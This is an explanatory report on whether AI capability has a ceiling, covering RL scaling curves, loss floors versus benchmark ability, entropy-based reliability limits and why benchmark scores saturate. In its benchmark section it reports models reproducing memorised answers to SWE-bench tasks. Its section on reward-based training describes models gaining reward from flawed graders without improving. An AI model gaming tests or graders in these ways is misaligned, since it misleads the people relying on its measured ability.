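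Other choices that moved the ceiling include the loss type, the formula that turns graded answers into parameter updates. Two newer formulas, CISPO and GSPO, reached clearly higher ceilings than DAPO when the researchers added them to the original method. DAPO limits how strongly any one token can affect an update, and raising that limit first raised the ceiling and then lowered it. Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model also raised the ceiling in the ScaleRL recipe:

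| ScaleRL run | Fitted ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, answers up to about 14,000 tokens, batch of 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Answers up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Batch of 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

The run with longer answers and the run with the largest batch took more than four times as long to reach half their eventual gain, so they looked worse early on. A developer who compared recipes after a few thousand hours would have rejected both.

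Some choices, such as how to rescale the grades before each update, mainly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Penalising long answers instead of cutting them off did not improve ScaleRL. Dividing a fixed batch into more problems with fewer attempts each, or fewer problems with more attempts each, made little difference to the ceiling or the speed.

The line between choices that affect speed and choices that move the asymptote is blurred. Khatri and colleagues list the data curriculum (which problems the model sees and when) among the choices that mostly affect speed, yet dropping problems that the model had nearly mastered raised the asymptote in their early experiments. In their summary, they also list the method of coordinating the two groups of processors as affecting speed, but they write in an appendix that it shifts the asymptote.

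### How uncertain these ceilings are

Three independent runs of ScaleRL gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015 either way, so Khatri and colleagues used a margin of error of 0.02. By that standard, the difference between 0.610 and 0.645 is probably real, but the difference between 0.605 and 0.610 could easily be due to chance.

This margin assumes the sigmoid and covers only chance differences between runs. The power law's ceilings of 1.0 and 0.74 for the longest run show that the choice of formula matters far more. Khatri and colleagues valued the sigmoid because it was stable, suits scores that cannot exceed 100%, and predicted later results accurately. The power law gave the right value only when they fitted it to late training, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours, which is little help to someone forecasting a long run from a short one.

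These are good reasons to use the sigmoid for planning. They are weaker evidence about the limit itself, partly because the fitting program searched only for limits between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have found a higher one for any recipe.

### When a line fits as well as a sigmoid

Other developers have reported no ceiling. Meta, for example, said that its Muse Spark model's training scores rose linearly with the logarithm of training steps. The study by Cheng and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell such a line from a sigmoid in advance. The line turned out to predict the mathematics run better, while the sigmoid better predicted the run that mixed mathematics and coding. For average scores, both curves had an R² above 0.99, meaning that they accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the fitted data. For single benchmarks, R² ranged from about 0.85 to 0.99.

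Some of the fitted ceilings are clearly artefacts. For the mathematics run, the sigmoid's ceiling on two of the five benchmarks was 100%, the highest value the program allowed. The fitted ceiling also depends on the unit used to measure training. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, it was 48.5% when Cheng and colleagues measured training in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they used steps, although the scores were the same. They warn that such values do not establish long-run ceilings.

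The study also directly compares training methods on one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base. In addition to the two reinforcement learning runs, the researchers trained a copy of the model to imitate 40,000 mathematics solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model), measured | 14.3% | 14.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics, fitted ceiling | 36.1% | 26.2% |
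| Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, fitted ceiling | 46.6% | 35.8% |
| Imitation of the larger model, measured | 63.0% | 48.7% |

Adding 5,000 coding problems to 48,000 mathematics problems raised the fitted ceiling in mathematics by about ten percentage points. Imitation raised the same base model's mathematics score well above both ceilings, so neither was a limit on what a model of this size could score. Imitation had the advantage of a stronger teacher, however, and it lowered the model's LiveCodeBench score from 29.4% to 18.8%. The ceiling fitted to the mathematics-only run may also be too low, since that run did not level off as the sigmoid predicted.

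Khatri and colleagues specify a "fixed model and training data" under their formula. An asymptote of this kind is also specific to the training method. An A of 0.61 means that this model, trained by this method on these problems, would eventually solve about 61% of similar problems if the curve keeps its shape.

### Could all methods share a limit?

Moving an asymptote a few times does not prove that it can move indefinitely. The recipes compared here have much in common, including the Transformer architecture and the gradual adjustment of parameters to reduce errors. They may differ only in how close they come to a shared limit.

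Some of Kim and colleagues' results fit this view. When they plotted the best loss of the standard, regularised and joint recipes against the amount of data, all three curves had exponents between 0.23 and 0.24 and floors between 1.89 and 1.96. We would expect this if every recipe approached the entropy of the text given unlimited data and compute. A better method would then reduce the data needed by a constant factor at every scale, but would approach the same loss. However, the evidence is thin, because each curve has only four points and the joint recipe's curve is still at about 2.7 nats at the largest dataset, far above the supposed common floor. A limit set by the Transformer rather than the text would produce the same pattern.

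With a fixed amount of data, a limit shared by all training methods is even harder to define. Kim and colleagues define their target as the lowest loss that a given training routine can reach from D tokens with any settings. Taking the minimum over all conceivable routines would remove the dependence on the routine, but that minimum is just the entropy, because one conceivable routine ignores the data and returns a predictor that already has the right probabilities. Nobody can write that routine, but including it means that 200 million tokens do not by themselves set a limit above the entropy. Any higher limit must come from something the known methods have in common, such as starting with no knowledge of language.

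Reinforcement learning may only make a model more likely to use reasoning that it could already produce. If so, the base model would set the limit for every version of the method. Cheng and colleagues looked for signs of this by allowing each model 1,024 attempts per problem. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen solved 27 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once. After training on mathematics, it solved 25, although its success rate on a single attempt rose from 16% to 33%. A difference of two problems could easily be chance, but the lack of any gain fits a shared limit.

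On BoxNet, a test of planning, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%, and to 67% when the training included code. Another model, Gemma, failed one BoxNet problem in all 1,024 attempts before training and solved it in 749 afterwards. This doesn't refute the idea that the base model sets the limit either, because a model that fails 1,024 times could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%. If the base model does set the limit, that limit may be high. Qwen's 27 out of 30 is 90%, roughly twice the higher of the two ceilings the sigmoid gave for single attempts.

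The most convincing evidence of a shared limit would be a proof, like the one for entropy, that covers a clearly defined class of methods. Researchers could also test methods on artificial data with a known entropy. If the losses of very different methods all leveled off at the same distance above that entropy, the methods would probably share an obstacle, and researchers could look for it by changing what the methods have in common.

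To show that better training cannot move the asymptote for real text or problems, methods with different architectures, objectives and sources of feedback would have to level off at about the same value, in measured results rather than extrapolations. New methods should also bring shrinking gains. The experiments with 200 million tokens do not yet show that pattern, since after a first improvement of 0.32 nats, successive changes lowered the loss by 0.09, 0.07 and 0.10. Researchers would also have to rule out ordinary faults such as mismatched rounding, which can cause a plateau that looks the same on a graph as one caused by the limits of the model.

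## Does a floor in loss imply a ceiling in capability?

Even if every training method shared one loss floor, a ceiling on capability would not follow from that alone. The argument needs further premises, which people who make it often leave unstated:

1. Loss cannot fall below some floor, E.
2. A model's ability depends only on its loss, and rises as loss falls.
3. Ability at a loss of E is not far above the ability of today's models.

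If ability is a function f(L) that rises as the loss L falls, no model can exceed f(E), where E is the floor in loss. But ability may also depend on things that loss does not measure, such as later training, time to reason and access to tools. If s stands for all of these, ability is f(L, s) and its limit is the highest value that f(E, s) can take for any s, but a loss curve contains no information about s.

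The safest premise is that loss has a floor, because no predictor's expected loss can be below the entropy of the text, and entropy is never negative. The position of the floor is much less certain. Competing fits to the Chinchilla data give different estimates of it, so f(E) would be uncertain even if f were known exactly.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure partly because ability seems to follow loss. Pachocki thinks the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on held-out code and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between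 0.68 and 0.70.

If these are natural logarithms, the first three values correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1, so the typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that produced new mathematics. Nobody in 2022 could have predicted from that change what the later model could do. thezvi quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. If so, nobody knows f well enough to say what a model at the floor could do, and Pachocki's expectations for 0.68 to 0.70 are also a guess.

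OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out dataset used for these measurements is small. thezvi also notes that the company changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, possibly without correcting for it. The newer tokeniser's longer tokens tend to raise the loss per token, which may hide some of the progress between the two models.

A more basic difficulty is that more than pretraining changed between GPT-3.5 and the models of 2026. Separating the effect of loss from the effects of the other changes requires comparing models with the same loss.

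### Equal loss, different capability

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki with several such comparisons. Jared Kaplan was first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The reply compares pretraining loss with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the values from Kaplan's charts:

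| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses of OpenAI and Anthropic models are not comparable with each other, because each company measures loss on its own data.

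From GPT-4o to o3, the loss changed by 0.002 and the index rose by 22 points. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so 22 points is roughly a year and a half of progress. The main difference between these models is that OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and the base-model losses don't measure the effect of this training.

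A floor in loss would imply a ceiling in capability only if loss gave an upper bound on capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound but not an upper one. GPT-4.5, a larger model than o3 but without the same training in reasoning, had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less.

Lower loss still tends to go with higher ability. Among Anthropic's 2026 models, Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 and an index of 169.9, Fable 5.2 had 0.237 and 179.4, and an unreleased model from November had 0.225 and 186.3. But the gain in the index per unit of loss varies. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points, while between Fable 5.2 and the November model, loss fell by 0.012 and the index rose by 6.9. An internal model from August with a loss of 0.238 scored 175.8, slightly below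 Opus 5.5, which scored 177.4 despite a higher loss of 0.243. At OpenAI, too, loss fell faster during 2026 without a comparable acceleration in the index, according to an analysis by the evaluation group METR that 机器之心 describes.

Developers can also raise a model's measured loss without making the model less capable after reinforcement learning. Kaplan's examples of changes that could do this include altering how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, adding other objectives to next-token prediction, and using text diffusion, which generates text without predicting one token after another. Kaplan raises this as a problem for limits on loss, since a developer could easily get around them, but it also shows that a high loss does not prove low ability.

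### Capability at a fixed perplexity

A few pairs of models might be unrepresentative. In November 2026, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the effect across 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their developers released them between January 2025 and July 2026, and they had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of each one's base model on recent text and code that none of them had seen in training, adjusted for differences in tokenisers, and fitted

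index = a − b·(log-perplexity of the base model) + c·(release date of the finished model)

The fit had an R² of 0.90 and put c at 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). If two models have base models that predict text equally well, the one released a year later would score about 6.9 points higher on average. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast.

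This formula predicts that if base models stopped improving, progress would continue at about half its previous speed. Ivanov likewise concludes, about Pachocki's proposal, that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The formula has no asymptote because Ivanov chose a straight line, and he fitted it to 18 months of data, so it is not evidence that progress at a fixed loss could go on forever.

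Ivanov calculated perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and obtained similar estimates from each. This partly answers the criticism that OpenAI's figures exaggerate progress because they measure loss only on code, which developers have increasingly emphasised in training.

Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models, especially if a cap on perplexity left later training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. In the regression, release date stands in for everything that changed over time, including better reinforcement learning and, probably, training on the output of stronger closed models. Those stronger models benefited from better pretraining, so 6.9 points a year may be too high if all pretraining stopped improving. It may also be too low, because all 19 models were already reasoning models, and so it leaves out the gain from ordinary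 models to reasoning models, which accounts for much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

The sample is also small. Newer models usually have better base models, so it is hard to separate the effects of loss and date. When Ivanov used only one developer's models, the estimate changed more, although 52% stayed within the error bars.

### Falling loss without rising accuracy

Loss can also fall while performance on a task stays the same. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, studied OPT and Pythia, two older families of open models, at sizes from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Over this range, loss fell by 31% and arithmetic accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%, but accuracy on the mathematics questions in MMLU stayed between 19% and 20%. Marín advises users of these models to expect very little improvement on such knowledge tasks beyond one or two billion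 parameters.

If that accuracy could not improve, it would be a capability ceiling that the models had reached long before their loss reached its floor. But MMLU questions have four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25%, as mlx.void.app's *Evaluation* explains. The OPT and Pythia models did no better than chance at any size. They did slightly worse, which can happen if a model tends to choose a particular letter.

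A score that stays at chance may be a ceiling, or it may be the flat beginning of a curve that rises later. On MMLU, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0% overall, but the largest, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%. Anyone who had tested only the smaller versions could have concluded that scale did not help.

Marín asks whether the plateau would also appear in LLaMA or GPT-4 and notes that modern systems use retrieval (searching a collection of documents for relevant passages) and extensive fine-tuning, which the study did not test. The result is good evidence that lower loss does not guarantee improvement on every task. We can infer little from it about the limits of current models, especially since GPT-6 Astra scores close to the maximum on FrontierMath, a far more difficult test.

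### Rare tokens that decide the answer

The remaining premise is that a model at the loss floor would not be much more capable than today's. By Hoffmann's original formula, Chinchilla was only 0.25 nats above the floor in 2022. That small gap makes the premise seem plausible but doesn't establish it, because loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little effect on whether an answer is right.

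Suppose that one token in every 1,000 is decisive, such as the choice of method in a proof or the sign of a term in a calculation, and that a model must get ten such tokens right to solve a problem. An earlier base model gives the right token a probability of 50% each time, while a later one gives it 95%. On the other 999 tokens, both models have an average loss of 0.900 nats.

| | Earlier model | Later model |
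|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right token at a decisive point | 50% | 95% |
| Loss on decisive tokens (nats) | 0.693 | 0.051 |
| Average loss on all tokens (nats) | 0.8998 | 0.8992 |
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 60% |

The average loss falls by 0.0006 nats, too little to show in figures rounded to two decimal places, but the chance of solving the problem rises about 600-fold. Even a perfect model could reduce the average loss on these tokens by only another 0.00005 nats, but it would solve the problem every time.

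If a fraction q of tokens is decisive and a model raises the probability of the right token at those positions from p1 to p2, the average loss falls by q·ln(p2/p1). The chance of getting n of them right in a row is multiplied by (p2/p1)^n. When decisive tokens are rare and the chain is long, a small drop in loss therefore accompanies a large increase in the chance of success.

The example is artificial, because real problems often allow several approaches and let a model recover from mistakes. It also works only if some of the remaining loss is on tokens that matter, and the last 0.25 nats could come mostly from obscure names, dates and turns of phrase. If models learn common patterns before rare ones, as Zou and colleagues assume, the remaining loss comes from rare patterns, but the average loss doesn't show whether these are rare facts or rare skills.

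Reinforcement learning can improve decisive tokens much more directly than pretraining can. Pretraining weights every token equally, so in this example the decisive ones make up only 0.1% of what the model learns to predict. Reinforcement learning grades the final answer, so the choices that change the grade have the most influence on training. The model may become much better at solving problems without becoming any better at predicting ordinary text.

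### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Predicting what someone will write can take more skill than writing it, because the writer may have information or have done work that the text has not yet revealed. Yudkowsky made this argument in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He was responding to a common reason to expect a low ceiling, which is that language models learn from human writing, so a perfect predictor would be about as capable as the people who wrote the text.

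One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list that gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Someone who writes "8,633 = 89 × 97" can choose 89 and 97 first and multiply them. A model that predicts text from left to right is given 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict what follows. A computer can still easily choose and multiply primes of several hundred digits, but no published method lets an ordinary computer factor their product in a practical amount of time.

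Scientific papers have the same asymmetry in a more useful form. Researchers learn the result of an experiment by running it, while a model reading the paper has to predict the result from the description of the method. It can do this well only to the extent that it understands the subject.

When a text gives a number such as 8,633 and then its prime factors, the factors add nothing to the text's entropy, because the number determines them. A predictor whose loss equalled the entropy would therefore have to factor every such number, however long. It would be far better than any human at such tasks, and the premise that the floor is close to today's loss would be badly wrong for many passages.

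This argument concerns the true entropy, not the constant in a fitted curve. If no model of practical scale learns to factor large numbers, a model that reached the fitted floor would be less capable than an ideal predictor. Text that requires such abilities may also be so rare that training does little to encourage them.

A model that predicts well does not automatically give good answers either. If most people who attempt a certain proof make a mistake, a good predictor of human writing will tend to make the same mistake, even if it has the information needed to avoid it. Such a model would need further training to produce correct work. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows only that next-token prediction can require more than human ability, not how capable future models will be.

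### A ceiling derived from entropy

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* makes a more rigorous case for a ceiling. Let X be the information in a prompt and Y the target answer. H(Y) is the entropy of the answer before anyone sees the prompt, and H(Y|X) is what remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information, I(X;Y), which measures how much the prompt reveals about the answer. The paper defines the reliability ceiling of a task as

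R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y) = 1 − H(Y|X)/H(Y)

If an answer has ten bits of entropy and the prompt resolves six of them, R* is 0.6.

The main theorem is that no model can achieve a reliability above R*, where reliability is I(Ŷ;Y)/H(Y), Y is the target and Ŷ is the model's answer. The model receives only the prompt X, and any randomness it adds is unrelated to the target, so once X is known, Ŷ contains no further information about Y. X and Ŷ together therefore contain exactly I(X;Y) of information about Y. Ŷ alone cannot contain more, so I(Ŷ;Y) is at most I(X;Y). Dividing by H(Y) gives the result, which holds for any architecture and any amount of training.

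H(Y|X) is also the loss floor in the paper's scaling formula. For a given H(Y), a higher floor therefore means a lower R*, so here a loss floor provably implies a ceiling. But that ceiling limits how much information the model's answer gives about one particular target, which is different from accuracy or quality.

Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and the prompt lets an ideal reader choose correctly 90% of the time. Then H(Y) is 1 bit, H(Y|X) is 0.47 bits, and R* is 0.53, so a reliability ceiling of 53% is compatible with 90% accuracy. In creative writing, the measure counts only information about the target story, so a story that most readers preferred to the target could score close to zero.

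For many tasks the capability ceiling is 100%. The paper includes formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code among these, because the prompt determines the correct result. Many different programs can meet the same specification, so the entropy of the program's exact text is above zero, and so is the loss floor. But R* is still 1 if every program that passes the tests counts as correct.

An R* of 1 doesn't mean that a model can reach it. A 600-digit number determines its prime factors, so R* is 1, but finding them may be impossible in practice. The theorem's limit depends only on the available information, not on the computation needed to use it.

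As an illustration, the paper compares the best model scores on different types of benchmark. On the mathematics benchmarks where leading models now score about the same, the top scores are all close to 100%, while top scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum. This fits the theory, although graders who disagree about writing could produce the same pattern.

### Errors in long answers

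The paper also argues that errors accumulate as an answer gets longer. If each token has at least an ε chance of making the answer unacceptable, the chance that none of L tokens does so is at most e^(−εL). With an ε of 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer succeeds at most 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer less than 0.005% of the time.

That would severely limit performance on long tasks, but it depends on the assumption that later tokens never repair an earlier error. Models that reason before answering can write a draft, find a mistake and start again. Only the final answer has to be acceptable, so an error in the reasoning does not necessarily ruin it. The paper itself includes a proof that a perfect checker that corrects errors along the way slows the decline. According to the paper, checking should work well for code, where many errors are visible close to where they occur, and poorly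 for poetry, where a line's quality may depend on lines that don't exist yet.

A separate result gives a minimum failure rate for a whole answer, based on its entropy and R*, but it rarely applies to tasks with a clear answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token can carry at most 15 bits. If a task's answers have about 3 bits of entropy per token, the formula gives a minimum failure rate above zero only when R* is below about 0.2, even if the model has to match the target exactly. The paper states that the bound is trivial for tasks whose answers are nearly determined.

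### Reasoning, tools and reward

Reasoning does not change R*. A model that reasons for an hour still has only the information in its prompt and parameters, and the theorem already allows for the best possible use of both. But reasoning can bring a model closer to the ceiling, and on a mathematics problem with an R* of 1, it could raise the model's score all the way to 100%. Pachocki notes, according to overfeed.news, that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower perplexity either. A model can therefore solve many more problems while its loss and the theoretical ceiling both stay the same.

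Tools can raise the ceiling itself by supplying new information. If a search or a laboratory test adds context C, the ceiling becomes I(X,C;Y)/H(Y), which is never lower than before. In the ten-bit example, a test that resolves three of the four missing bits raises R* from 0.6 to 0.9. The paper divides the missing information into a resolvable part, which someone could in principle provide, and a subjective part, which has no fixed value. If the last bit is a matter of taste, no tool can raise the ceiling above 0.9. For factual questions and medical diagnosis, the paper assumes there is no subjective part, so enough context could raise the ceiling to 100%.

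An AI system that can run experiments may also obtain information that no human text contains. The entropy of existing text given its usual context is then the wrong measure of the system's limits, because the system has a different context.

In pretraining, the target is the token that a person actually wrote, while reinforcement learning counts any answer the grader accepts as a success, including answers that no person has ever written. The theorem can still apply if Y stands for the correct result instead of a human's text, but the relevant entropy is then the uncertainty about the correct result. That entropy is zero for a well-posed mathematics problem, and a loss curve measured on human text does not estimate it.

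Marín's plateau doesn't apply to these systems either, because the OPT and Pythia models in the study had no reward-based training and did not use tools. Such training, however, depends on an accurate grader. A proof checker can reliably determine whether a proof is correct, but a grader of essays or strategic advice may be wrong or reward the wrong qualities, and the model can then keep gaining reward without improving at the task.

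## Why do benchmark scores flatten near the top?

Many benchmark curves flatten as scores approach 100%, but much of this flattening comes from the tests rather than from a ceiling on the models' ability. Scores are still a natural place to look for such a ceiling. They reflect much of what loss leaves out, because developers test models after all their training and usually give them time to reason.

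### Percentages and log-odds

A score can't exceed 100%, so one that keeps rising must eventually rise more slowly. Converting the score to log-odds removes this limit. If a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds are 0 at a score of 50% and increase without limit as the score approaches 100%.

| Score | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Log-odds | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
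|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 1.39 | | |
| 90% | 100 | 2.20 | 10 | 0.81 |
| 95% | 50 | 2.94 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 97.5% | 25 | 3.66 | 2.5 | 0.72 |
| 98.75% | 12.5 | 4.37 | 1.25 | 0.71 |

Each row has half as many wrong answers as the one above it, so the gains in points shrink quickly even though the gains in log-odds are nearly equal.

The sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues fit to reinforcement learning also becomes a straight line when log-odds are plotted against log compute, provided the score starts at 0 and the asymptote is 100%. In that case the odds are (C/Cmid)^B, where C is compute, Cmid is the compute at which the score reaches 50%, and B sets the steepness of the curve. The log-odds are therefore B·ln(C/Cmid), which rises at a constant rate with log compute. A curve that levels off at 100% is therefore not evidence that progress is slowing.

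Neither accuracy nor error rate measures ability directly, and which one matters depends on how the model is used. When a model improves from 95% to 97.5% accuracy, someone who checks every answer anyway gains little, but someone who lets it handle 1,000 cases unsupervised has about 25 mistakes to repair instead of about 50.

Log-odds also magnify noise near the top. On a test of 41 questions, going from 20 correct answers to 21 adds 0.10 to the log-odds, while going from 39 to 40 adds 0.72. One lucky answer near the top can therefore look like a large improvement. Nearly full scores also reveal little about how models differ. In the results OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, six recent models scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, so the range was about seven questions. But five of the same models ranged from 21.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench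 Science, a newer test.

### Wrong answers in the key

Errors in a test lower the highest score a model can reach. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 50 of 1,000 questions, and models never give those wrong answers. A model that answers every question correctly then scores 95%, and one with a true accuracy of q scores 0.95q.

| True accuracy | Measured score | Log-odds of measured score |
|---|---|---|
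| 90% | 85.5% | 1.77 |
| 95% | 90.25% | 2.23 |
| 97.5% | 92.6% | 2.53 |
| 98.75% | 93.8% | 2.72 |
| 100% | 95% | 2.94 |

The model's own errors halve from each row to the next until they disappear, but the measured curve flattens even in log-odds. At a true accuracy of 97.5%, about two-thirds of the recorded mistakes come from errors in the answer key. A model that scored well above 95% on this test would have to give some of the same wrong answers as the key, perhaps because it had memorised them.

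Audits of real benchmarks have found far more than 5% bad items. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of a problem, and succeeds if its changes pass tests it has not seen. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required particular details of the solution. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the problem description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features missing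 from the description. The remaining 7 had other faults.

If no correct solution could pass those 82 problems, the maximum score would be 83.6%. The failure rate on the other 418 would have fallen from about 10% to 3% in six months, which is rapid progress rather than a slowdown. But this calculation is probably too generous to the models, because some of them had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description did not, and correctly said that the parameter came from a later release of the software. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of another task and its solution from the task's identification number alone.

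Faulty tests had lowered the scores and memorised answers had raised them, so neither the 80.9% score nor the slow rise towards it measured coding ability well. The audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, and the other 362 may also have faults. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had even more errors. Its maintainer, Epoch AI, originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. In June it released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), that fixed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all.

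Automatic grading can fail too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that a faulty grader rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 on one problem.

The software that connects a model to a test, called a harness, can also limit the model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. If scores had flattened in the low sixties, the harness would have been what limited them.

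### Easy questions, hard questions and a common scale

Even a test without errors can produce a plateau if its questions differ greatly in difficulty. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse human exams, describes how. In its usual form, the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, P is 50%. The constant a, called the discrimination, determines how sharply P rises as ability passes the difficulty. The log-odds of a correct answer are a(θ − b), so they rise linearly with ability.

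A test score is the average of many such curves. The next table compares two invented tests, both with a = 2. One has 80 questions of difficulty 0 and 20 of difficulty 6. The other has its questions spread evenly over the whole-number difficulties from 0 to 6.

| Ability | Easy and very hard questions only | Evenly spread questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 9% |
| 1 | 70% | 22% |
| 2 | 79% | 36% |
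| 3 | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 64% |
| 5 | 82% | 78% |
| 6 | 90% | 91% |
| 7 | 98% | 98% |

Ability rises by the same amount from each row to the next. Between abilities of 2 and 4, the score on the first test hardly moves, while the score on the second rises steadily. The first test plateaus only because it has no questions of medium difficulty. A sigmoid fitted to its scores in the first five rows would give a ceiling of about 80%.

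Contest mathematics had gaps of this kind in 2025. Epoch AI found that public models solved more than 95% of problems rated 5 or lower for difficulty. On problems rated 6 or 7, GPT-5 scored above 67% and solved every problem at least once in four attempts. Another model, Deep Think, failed all ten attempts at each of two problems rated 8 and 9. Models that year could therefore have scored near 100% or near zero on a test, depending on which difficulty ratings it included.

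Item response theory can also put several tests on one scale, provided some models have taken more than one of them. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easier test and model B scores 90%. On a harder test, B scores 20% and C scores 60%. If both tests have a discrimination of 1, B is 2.20 units above A and C is 1.79 units above B, so C is 3.99 units above A even though A and C never took the same test. The theory predicts that C would score about 98% on the easier test, only about 8 points above B, compared with its 40-point lead on the harder test.

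Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies this method to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, so it can keep rising after individual tests saturate. However, the distances between models depend on which S-shaped curve is assumed. Another might fit the scores just as well and give the same order but different gaps.

The theory can also help find bad questions. If strong models fail a question at least as often as weak ones, the question's fitted discrimination will be near zero or negative, and its answer key is worth checking. Some versions of the formula replace the maximum of 1 with a lower constant, to allow for questions that even very able test-takers sometimes get wrong. That constant is as hard to estimate as any other asymptote.

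### Sudden jumps from strict scoring

The scoring rule can produce both a sudden jump and a plateau while the model improves smoothly. Imagine a task whose answers are ten tokens long. The loss on each token halves with every tenfold increase in scale, and an answer counts only if all ten tokens are right. If the errors are independent, the results are:

| Scale | Loss per token (nats) | Wrong tokens per answer | Answers entirely right |
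|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 6.3 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.500 | 3.9 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.250 | 2.2 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.125 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 0.6 | 54% |
| 100,000 | 0.031 | 0.3 | 73% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 0.2 | 86% |

The last column starts flat, climbs steeply and then begins to flatten again. Nothing in the loss corresponds to either bend.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument. Other researchers had called an ability emergent if small models lacked it and larger ones suddenly had it. Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. The models' accuracy seemed to jump with size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. With many more test questions, the smaller models also showed some ability, which a short test can easily miss. For example, the model at scale 10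 in the table would score zero on a 100-question test about half the time. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules: exact match and a strict multiple-choice score. The researchers also created artificial jumps in image models by choosing strict scores.

Jason Wei, who helped popularise the idea of emergence, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that the strict score is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and an answer of 37 is not much use to them, even if it would earn partial credit. On this view, the jump is real for the user, even if a finer measure could have predicted it.

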